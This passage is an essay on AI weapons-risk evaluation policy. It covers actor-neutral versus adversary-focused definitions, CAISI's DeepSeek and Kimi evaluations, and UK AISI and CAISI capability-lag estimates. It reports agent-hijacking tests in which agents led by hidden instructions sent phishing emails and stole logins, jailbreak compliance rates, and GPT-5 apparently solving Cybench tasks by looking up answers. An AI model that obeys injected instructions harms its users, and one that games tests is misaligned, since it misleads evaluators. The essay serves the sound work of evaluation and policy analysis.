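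The other definition has no legal force. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes research for policymakers, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. In its section on biological and chemical risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that AI can "help malicious actors overcome technical and regulatory obstacles" and that, by lowering the expertise required, it could end up "allowing more actors to cause harm". The list of those that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. Chinese and British nominees would probably not have advised on the same text if it had treated either country as the threat.

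An actor-neutral definition doesn't stop anyone from reporting who carried out an attack. Bengio and colleagues mention states when they have evidence, noting in their section on cyberattacks that AI developers increasingly report misuse by attackers, some of them linked to nation-states.

### Why start from the harm

The simplest argument for actor-neutral testing is that defenders need a vaccine or a patch whoever is responsible for the threat. A virus infects people in the same way whether a terrorist, an army or a careless laboratory released it, and an exploit for a browser flaw works for anyone who runs it. Defenders can start work once they know what AI models make possible, even if they don't know who will use it. However, the same virus may kill more people if a military program releases it, because such a program can usually make more of the pathogen and deliver it better than a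 small group could.

Models also cross borders more easily than most things that governments try to control. A hacking group that was probably Chinese used Anthropic's model, and whoever breached the South Korean banks reportedly used one of DeepSeek's. Many specialized AI tools for biology are free to download. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Closed models can leak, and the European Commission's chapter lists model theft as a source of risk. The developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to who will have a copy a year later.

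This argument is stronger against ranking models by country than against CAISI's work as a whole, because CAISI also tests American models before release. It would be a strong objection to a program that examined only a rival's models.

Supporters of neutral testing also expect other countries to trust the results more. After Lutnick used CAISI's DeepSeek results to promote American AI, officials elsewhere could reasonably wonder whether the tests had served that message. If the method is public and an institute in another country gets the same score, those officials no longer have to judge anyone's motives. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes openness as the default. It also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, though it mainly means ties to the developer.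 A government that promotes its own AI industry arguably has a conflict too.

Openness about statistics would also make it harder to overstate who is ahead. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly lie anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. Weapons tests are harder for others to repeat, though. The institute advises sharing datasets on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks only with vetted recipients, because they may contain detailed instructions. Although any country can rerun Cybench, very few will be able to rerun a confidential test about making a pathogen. The others will have to take the result partly on trust, however neutral its wording.

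A threshold that depends on a list of foreign adversaries can change for reasons unrelated to AI. H.R. 9363 takes its definition of a foreign adversary from defense procurement law. If Congress amended that law because of a dispute over drones or batteries, for example, it could also change which countries' models the center has to evaluate. The amendment would not affect a threshold such as "a non-expert could produce live virus with the model's help."

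However, neutral wording can't make a government keep the threshold. President Biden's 2023 definition of dangerous models named no country, and President Trump revoked the order that contained it. The governments that prefer neutral wording have also agreed on few thresholds. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds by the next summit, in France. More than two years later, the network's first guidance document contained no risk thresholds.

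### How neutral the documents are

None of the main documents on this side names an enemy country, but they differ in the kinds of user they cover:

| Document | Weapons risks | Feared user | State weapons programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Chemical, biological | Non-state actors | Not mentioned |
| Kyle's letter, 2025 | Chemical, biological, cyber | Mostly unspecified | Not mentioned |
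| European Commission's chapter | CBRN, cyber | Malicious actors | Not excluded |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Chemical, biological, cyber | Malicious actors, often novices | Mentioned, with little public evidence on chemical and biological weapons |

The narrowest is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed on 22 May. They recognized that severe risks could arise if a model were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This is an example of a severe risk and doesn't rule out others, but it is the only weapons criterion in the statement. An institute that built its tests from it would have no reason to test what a model could do for a state program.

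The ministers probably had legal as well as diplomatic reasons for the restriction. In the same paragraph they affirmed the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which already prohibit member states from having such weapons. They also cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires governments to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. On this reading, AI testing can focus on non-state actors because existing treaties deal with states. The 27 governments must also have found it easier to agree about terrorists than about one another. The resulting criterion leaves out states, the actors most able to turn a model's advice into a working weapon.

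The restriction is easy to miss because the agreed wording appears only in the notes at the end of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. The summary at the top uses the phrase "malicious actors", which could include a government.

The EU code, by contrast, seems to use the broader phrase deliberately. Its glossary defines "non-state external threats" as hostile operations by groups outside government against a target organization, but its definition of CBRN risk doesn't include that limit. Bengio and colleagues also use the broader phrase, but they had less evidence to support it. They explain that data on chemical and biological risks is often classified, especially when it concerns how states use AI. Most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, harmless substitute tasks and studies of novices. Novices are the group that researchers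 can most easily study in public, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that they are the main danger.

UK AISI's position is neutral about where a dangerous model comes from, but the institute serves Britain and its allies. In the announcement, Kyle promised to protect British citizens and those of allies from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". In his written statement, he called on "the democratic world" to maintain its leadership in AI and said that Britain would share the institute's research with its allies. This is ordinary for a government body and doesn't bias a test score. But it means the British government, like the American one, sees AI partly as a contest between political systems. The difference is that Kyle kept the contest out of the description of what the institute tests.

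Outsiders also can't easily check whether UK AISI treats all models alike. Kyle promised to test models from everywhere, but when Remler complained 16 months later about the institute's silence on Chinese models, the public record did not show whether the institute had kept that promise.

The institute has a more direct link to military concerns through its partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Kyle told Parliament that the two work closely together to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI, meaning those useful for both research and weapons. Testing for chemical and biological weapons risks requires people who understand these weapons, and in Britain many of them work for Dstl. Much the same is true in the United States, where CAISI works with the Department of Energy. But because a defense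 laboratory has to think about particular states and their weapons, some of the joint work may be adversary-centered, although no public document shows this.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for its own defense and security work. She warned that superficial testing could clear systems for such use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluations independent of partnerships with industry. Her reading goes beyond the text of Kyle's letter, which describes assessing capabilities and does not mention adopting models for defense. Her concern about independence is better supported. The government announced the testing institute's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so an institute that is neutral between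 countries can still face pressure to be lenient with a company its government wants to work with.

### Means and intent

People who prefer to keep adversaries in view have a serious objection to all this. Capability is only one part of risk, they argue, and a test that ignores who has the means and the intent to use a weapon can't show where the danger lies. Written as a sum over groups of possible attackers, the harm that a model adds is roughly

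added harm = Σᵢ aᵢ × (qᵢ − pᵢ) × hᵢ

where aᵢ is the number of attacks that group i attempts, pᵢ its chance of success without the model, qᵢ its chance with the model, and hᵢ the harm from one success. (The formula ignores attacks that a group attempts only because it has the model.) The difference in brackets is the uplift. The number of attempts depends on intent, while the chances of success and the harm depend heavily on means.

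Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose small groups make 50 attempts and a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, which adds one successful attack on average. Suppose also that a state makes one attempt and the model raises its chance from 80% to 81%, which adds a hundredth of a successful attack. If the state's weapon would do 1,000 times as much harm, the model adds ten times as much expected harm through the state as through all the small groups. If the state's weapon would do only ten times as much harm, the model adds ten times as much expected harm through the small groups. The model's uplift is the same in both cases, so no test of the model could show which actor adds more expected harm.

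Supporters of neutral testing can accept the formula and reply that none of its terms requires naming a country. The European Commission's chapter lists the potential "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the factors providers should consider. It also requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being studied. Its glossary describes an attacker by resources alone, as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. An evaluator could write a similar profile for a government laboratory with hundreds of scientists and secure facilities. That profile would fit several countries and remain usable if one of them changed sides.

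Intent is also much harder to measure than capability, and it can change faster than an institute can redesign its tests. This is a good reason to keep estimates of intent out of the score, but a weaker reason to ignore intent when deciding what to test first or which vaccines to stockpile. Those decisions depend on how many attacks to expect and from whom, which intelligence agencies can estimate better than a testing institute can. An institute could measure uplift for several actor profiles and leave the agencies to judge which governments or groups match them.

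UK AISI's links with Dstl and the intelligence community would allow such a division of work. But neither its public remit nor the network's guidance includes a profile of a state program, and the Seoul criterion gives evaluators less reason to write one. Unless evaluators specify a user with a state's resources, they will mostly measure how much a model helps people with very few resources.

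## What the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation measured, and what it left out

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the AI Action Plan had instructed it to do for frontier models from the PRC. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, no government agency had comprehensively compared DeepSeek's models with the leading American ones before. CAISI compared the models on hacking, coding, science, mathematics, cost, security and politics, but the published results include no test of whether they could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

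### The models and the tests

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's tests of three DeepSeek models: R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1, the most capable. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and political content.

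The four American models had different roles. GPT-5 and Opus 4 represented the frontier, and gpt-oss was the only one with open weights, as DeepSeek's models have. CAISI used GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, for the cost comparison. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI paired it with V3.1 because the two performed similarly, but acknowledged that the match was imperfect.

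"U.S. models" in the results therefore means models from two companies. MeriTalk noted that CAISI had left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI with a record of producing misinformation and hateful language. The evaluation also included no models from Google or Meta, or from any country other than the United States and China. A different selection of American models could have changed the pooled American figures, especially on safeguards.

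CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The results therefore describe the models, not DeepSeek's app or online service.

### What each figure compares

NIST's summary gives six main results, each comparing something different. Some of the scores behind them are in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, and others are in Ticong's article.

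| Headline | What it compares | Figures behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20% more software and cyber tasks solved | Best American model, relative to V3.1 | 66.7% against 54.8% on software repairs; 73.5% against 40.0% on one cyber test |
| 35% lower cost | GPT-5-mini's average cost on 13 benchmarks, relative to V3.1's | About 65 cents for each dollar |
| 12 times more likely to follow hijackers' instructions | R1-0528's average rate, relative to that of American frontier models | For the older R1, 37% against 4% on stealing login codes |
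| 94% against 8% | Share of openly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 against American models | The two rates themselves |
| Four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models, relative to American ones | For V3.1, 12% of answers in Chinese and 5% in English, against 2 to 3% |
| Downloads up nearly 1,000% | DeepSeek downloads, relative to January 2025 | Nearly eleven times as many |

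The 20% is a ratio of scores, not a difference in percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in open-source software, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 12 points, solving about 22% more tasks. The gap was much wider on the two published cyber benchmarks. On Cybench, which uses capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 84% more than V3.1. This is why iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* could report a lead of up to 80% from the same evaluation.

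GPT-5 may have gained part of its Cybench score by cheating. In a separate analysis, NIST identified three instances in which GPT-5 solved a problem by finding the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. But three of the benchmark's 40 problems account for only 7.5 points, so GPT-5 would still have been far ahead without them.

Outside software and hacking, the American lead was small or depended on GPT-5. The best American score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, was 90.2%, and V3.1 scored 89.0%. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks with published scores: GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two mathematics competitions.

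MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable American model. But if GPT-5-mini costs 35% less than V3.1, then V3.1 costs 1/0.65 times as much as GPT-5-mini, or about 54% more. Ticong reports that V3.1 had the lower list price but cost more once CAISI counted retries and the full cost of finishing a task. The cost comparison matters to a company choosing a supplier but has almost no bearing on weapons risks.

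The hijacking tests measured how often AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. According to Daily Security Review, DeepSeek's V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model wrote none.

A twelvefold ratio is compatible with very different absolute rates. If American agents obey the attacker 1% of the time, DeepSeek's obey 12% of the time; if American agents obey 5% of the time, DeepSeek's obey 60%. The ratio may also depend on how hard the attackers try. CAISI later helped analyze a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they succeeded at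 least once against every model. Success rates still differed sharply between models, and attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. CAISI's finding that some models are much safer than others therefore holds up, but a fixed set of known attacks probably makes the best models look safer than they would be against someone who keeps inventing new attacks.

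As part of its work on foreign influence, CAISI tested the models for political narratives with 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. In Chinese, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, but in English only about twice as often. Because CAISI ran the model's weights itself, a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the pattern.

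The growth in downloads is measured from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so it starts from a low base. Downloads also don't show how many people use a model, or for what. Usage figures are somewhat better evidence. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in CAISI's comparison received in its first month.

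### The American open-weight model

gpt-oss is the closest match for DeepSeek's models because it is both American and open-weight. The published scores, in percent of tasks solved, can be compared directly. The last column shows the scores of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that CAISI tested two months later.

| Benchmark | Best of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
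|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
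| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. It solved 29% more software repair tasks than gpt-oss, a larger margin than Opus 4's 22% lead over V3.1. If CAISI had compared only open-weight models, its headline about software could have favored DeepSeek.

The two exceptions are the cyber tests, the only ones in the table directly connected to attacks. On both, gpt-oss scored higher than all three DeepSeek models. It led V3.1 by about four problems out of 40 on Cybench, which could be chance, and by even less on CVE-Bench. Either way, the scores don't show that DeepSeek had given hackers a more capable tool than OpenAI had already given them.

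NIST's summary pools the American models in its headline security figures, so those figures don't include a separate hijacking or jailbreak rate for gpt-oss. Either Chinese origin or open weights could explain DeepSeek's weak safeguards, and gpt-oss is the only model in the study that could help to separate the two explanations. Ticong reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12% of jailbroken requests about subjects such as phishing and malware, compared with 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models. If the American range includes gpt-oss, open weights alone can't explain DeepSeek's result, and the more likely cause is how much safety training each developer did.

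### What the results show about weapons

CAISI's capability tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, and science and general knowledge. One of the science tests, GPQA, includes chemistry and biology, but at most it measures scientific knowledge that both weapons projects and many harmless projects might use. R1-0528 scored 81.3% on it, slightly above Opus 4's 78.8%. CAISI reported no test of whether a model could plan a synthesis, troubleshoot work with a pathogen or help with any other step toward a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also reported no experiment with human participants, so it did not measure uplift of any kind.

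Weapons therefore come into the evaluation only through the cyber tasks and the malicious requests. The two results point in opposite directions. By capability, the American models were the more dangerous, since they solved more hacking problems. By willingness to help, DeepSeek's were. A rough way to combine them is

chance of useful help ≈ c × s

where c is the share of malicious requests that the model answers and s is the share of such tasks it can do. As an illustration, let the jailbreak results stand for c and Cybench for s, although the two tests used different tasks. For R1-0528 the product is 0.94 × 0.355, or about 33%. For GPT-5, using the pooled American rate, it is 0.08 × 0.735, or about 6%. A casual attacker with a well-known jailbreak would have done much better with DeepSeek's model, even though it was less capable.

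The ranking changes for an attacker who can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Every open-weight model would then comply with nearly all requests, so only capability would matter, which is about 36% for R1-0528, 40% for V3.1 and 50% for gpt-oss. CAISI's most striking figure comes from the gap in refusals, which mostly measures the danger from people who can't or won't retrain a model.

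The hijacking test measures the risk of depending on a rival's model, not weapons risk. The victim of a hijacking is the person or company using the agent, and the attacker needs no access to the model.

UK AISI had already begun trying to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and its work later included the safeguards of GPT-5, one of CAISI's reference models. In 2026 CAISI added biology questions to its own safeguards test for GLM-5.2. Other American agencies may have tested DeepSeek's models for weapons risks in secret, but the public evaluation doesn't show what they found.

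### "American vs. adversary AI"

In a statement within NIST's summary, Lutnick called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". CAISI was more careful in its report. It called the findings preliminary, acknowledged known methodological limitations in its measurements, and wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task", as quoted by MeriTalk.

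"Far behind" is a fair description of DeepSeek's hacking results, but not of its general knowledge results, where V3.1 was about one point from the best American model. Lutnick also warned against relying on "foreign AI", but the only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese company. The results can't show whether a French or South Korean model would be dangerous to use.

Lutnick also treated DeepSeek's weakness as part of the danger. That makes sense for a customer, who wants a model that is both capable and secure. For weapons risks the opposite is true, because a model that trails far behind is less useful to an attacker. In NIST's account of open problems in measurement, CAISI staff have warned that some AI evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting", and Lutnick's statement is a good example.

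Members of Congress and their advisers drew on the security findings. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The evidence is only partly relevant to that bill, because CAISI tested model weights on its own machines, while DeepSeek on an ordinary phone usually means the app, which sends what the user types to the company's servers. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said the evaluation confirmed that PRC models are easier to subvert, more likely to push party narratives and spreading fast, and called this "Huawei on steroids". All three of his points correspond to results in the evaluation, but none is about weapons.

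Eric Hartford, the harshest named critic, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford develops models with their refusals removed, so he has an obvious interest in defending open weights, which he discloses. His central point is that CAISI found no backdoors, spyware or data theft, and NIST's summary reports none. He accuses NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's online service and a local copy, and he invites readers to run the weights and confirm that nothing leaves the machine. That is a fair test for spying, but it would not reveal whether a model writes insecure code when a prompt mentions certain subjects, which is the kind of flaw CrowdStrike reported.

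The four American models that CAISI compared with DeepSeek included gpt-oss, which is open, so Hartford is wrong to complain that it tested no other open models. He calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures. He is right that including Meta's Llama and France's Mistral would have helped. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* shows that such a comparison was practical, reporting that researchers at Cisco and its subsidiary Robust Intelligence had included Llama 3.1 in a jailbreak test of DeepSeek-R1 early in 2025.

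His complaint about private benchmarks is partly justified because outsiders can't check those results, though keeping the questions private also keeps developers from training on them. The benchmarks in the table above are public, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun them on DeepSeek's weights. He also objects that CAISI looked for Chinese bias but not American bias. The American models' baseline rate of 2 to 3% covers only Chinese party narratives, so it doesn't measure how often those models repeat Washington's.

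Hartford attributes the jailbreak results to a smaller budget for safety training rather than to malice, which is plausible and consistent with the published results. The cause makes no difference to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, but this explanation weakens "adversary AI" as a description, since a company in any country could spend less on safety.

Axios, MeriTalk and Ticong quoted no reply from DeepSeek or the Chinese government. The Chinese work closest to a response is technical. Researchers from Beihang University, the security company 360 and other institutions published a safety evaluation of DeepSeek's models about six months before CAISI did (Ying, Zheng et al., 2025). They tested for unsafe content in Chinese and English, used questions written for Chinese social conditions, and covered both text and image models. Huawei and Zhejiang University built a modified version,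 DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Both projects suggest that some Chinese institutions, whatever they thought of Lutnick's language, also saw DeepSeek's safeguards as a problem worth addressing.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the missing weapons test

CAISI's next published evaluation of a Chinese model was shorter and had even less to do with misuse than the one in September. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, CAISI tested it that month, and NIST published the results on 12 December. The results cover capabilities, political content and adoption. CAISI repeated the political test and extended it to Spanish and Arabic, but reported no hijacking or jailbreak results.

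NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The cyber results varied by benchmark, however. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi solved 38% more tasks than V3.1 on CVE-Bench. Averaged over both benchmarks, the improvement was 18%, close to the margin NIST had presented in September as evidence that DeepSeek lagged. Kimi also scored higher than GPT-5 on one of the mathematics competitions.

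On the political test, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions, so these figures can't be compared with the September ones. NIST calls the result a measure of censorship, but the score counts agreement, so a heavily censored model that refused to discuss Tiananmen at all might score low.

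A month after its release, the model had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1. An attacker looking for a free model in late 2025 could have found gpt-oss, an American model, at least as easily as either of the others.

To assess weapons risk with an evaluation like this, CAISI would need proxy tasks from a weapons pathway, a human baseline for each task, and a threshold set in advance. It would also need to test open-weight models with their refusals removed. CAISI has since started measuring the capability gap between countries in months, and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but this measure is not a substitute for a threshold.

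If a model crossed the threshold, the next step would be a trial with people. The comparison group should have the internet and also the best open-weight models already available, because nobody can recall those. What matters about a new release is

added uplift = P(success with existing tools and the new model) − P(success with existing tools)

In a hypothetical example, novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 1% of the time with only the internet, 5% when they also have gpt-oss, and 6% when they have a new Chinese model as well. The two models together add five percentage points, but the Chinese model adds only one beyond gpt-oss. An evaluator who left gpt-oss out of the comparison could blame a Chinese company for help that an American company had already made available.

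Trials like this are slow, and developers may replace the model before the results are ready. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of running such studies, based on interviews with 16 people who run them. The solutions it documents include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems with recorded versions, which would let evaluators repeat a trial on a newer model without redesigning it. NIST published its draft guidance on measuring uplift on 24 November 2026, almost fourteen months after the DeepSeek evaluation.

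## Which gap matters: between countries, or between open and closed models?

In 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested several of the same Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Their measurements nearly agree, but CAISI used them to estimate how far China is behind the United States, while UK AISI used them to estimate how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Both institutes expressed the gap as a capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of another that matches it on the same tests.

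An official who wants to know whether export controls are slowing Chinese developers needs the lag between countries, while a hospital's security staff need the lag between open and closed models to estimate when criminals will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best.

### From scores to months

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. As in the GLM-5.2 evaluation, model i's chance of solving task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are therefore e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capability. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten.

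GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 Pro 800. The difference is 460 points, so the ratio of their odds is

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. V4 Pro's are about 1 to 14, so it solves the task about 7% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro still succeeds about 88% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points, so the true ratio between the two models' odds could plausibly be from about 11 to 18.

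To estimate the lag in months from the score, CAISI looked for an American model that performed about as well as V4 Pro. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI therefore reported that the PRC lagged by about eight months, and added that American models tend to lead by roughly that much.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. On one of those two, PortBench, which involves rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, but the choice of tests alone changed the estimated lag by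 six months.

The gap also varies by subject. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's difficult capture-the-flag problems, while V4 Pro solved about 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the problems. The two models tied at 96% on one mathematics competition. CAISI's overall score gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so hacking makes up a fifth of it. None of the score comes from tasks that are steps toward making a biological or chemical weapon.

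A lag measured in months depends on how fast the leaders improve as well as on the gap in ability. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so the best American models had gained roughly 460 points in the eight months before GPT-5.5. If they had improved half as fast, the same 460-point gap would have been a lag of sixteen months. The lag can even shrink while the gap in ability grows, if the leaders speed up enough.

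Like any measure of relative advantage, a lag doesn't show whether either model is past a weapons threshold. If the threshold were 700 points, both GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro would be past it. At 1,100 only GPT-5.5 would be, and at 1,500 neither would. CAISI set no threshold in this evaluation. With one, the lag could be used to forecast when a Chinese model would reach it. If the best American model reached it in April, a Chinese model could be expected to do so around December.

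### GLM-5.2, measured twice

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and both institutes published results for it in July. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks and placed the model near Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Its overall capabilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Based on these release dates, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall.

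In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI used its own tests. The first set had 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. They ranged from problems for a data analyst with little security knowledge to problems for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every difficulty level.

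The second set used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and stalled around step 11. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

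| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Gap reported | PRC models behind American models | Open-weight models behind closed models |
| Closest match in cyber | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, Opus 4.5 on ranges |
| Lag in cyber | About 4 months, from the release dates | 4 to 7 months |
| Other subjects | Software, science, mathematics | None |
| Advice | None | Prepare before the capability is available without safeguards |

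Two institutes with different tasks arrived at the same American model, which makes the result more convincing than either evaluation alone. CAISI also used both labels in its text, describing GLM-5.2 as "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The disagreement is only about whether to put "closed" or "U.S." on the chart.

UK AISI's figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the narrow tasks, V4 Pro matched a model five months older. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. So V4 Pro's lag on that test must have been longer than seven months.

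The institute also reported that the gap had narrowed from an earlier range of 6–10 months, measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check it. Comparisons over time are also difficult. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that measuring all past models on one fixed set is a mistake. UK AISI did use a fixed set, leaving out 26 of its 96 narrow tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. When it ran the full suite with a much larger budget, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. This lends some support to the 2026 figures, but it doesn't help confirm that the gap has narrowed.

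The two institutes also compared prices differently. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, which is useful to a company choosing a supplier. UK AISI looked at the cost of an attack. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if the model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

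UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar ability and remove its refusals. UK AISI repeated the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and in defenses that use AI. This reasoning and advice apply wherever the open-weight model comes from. CAISI's assessment gives defenders no advice, although they could draw much the same conclusion from its numbers.

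### Kimi K3 and the joint assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that China had shown it could close the gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. The following week, the two institutes published a joint assessment that found the model's hacking ability was far from the frontier.

One of the two tests in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is ExploitBench, which contains 41 browser flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and the most capable American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so small differences in score mean little. But the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and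 the top American models is far too large to explain that way.

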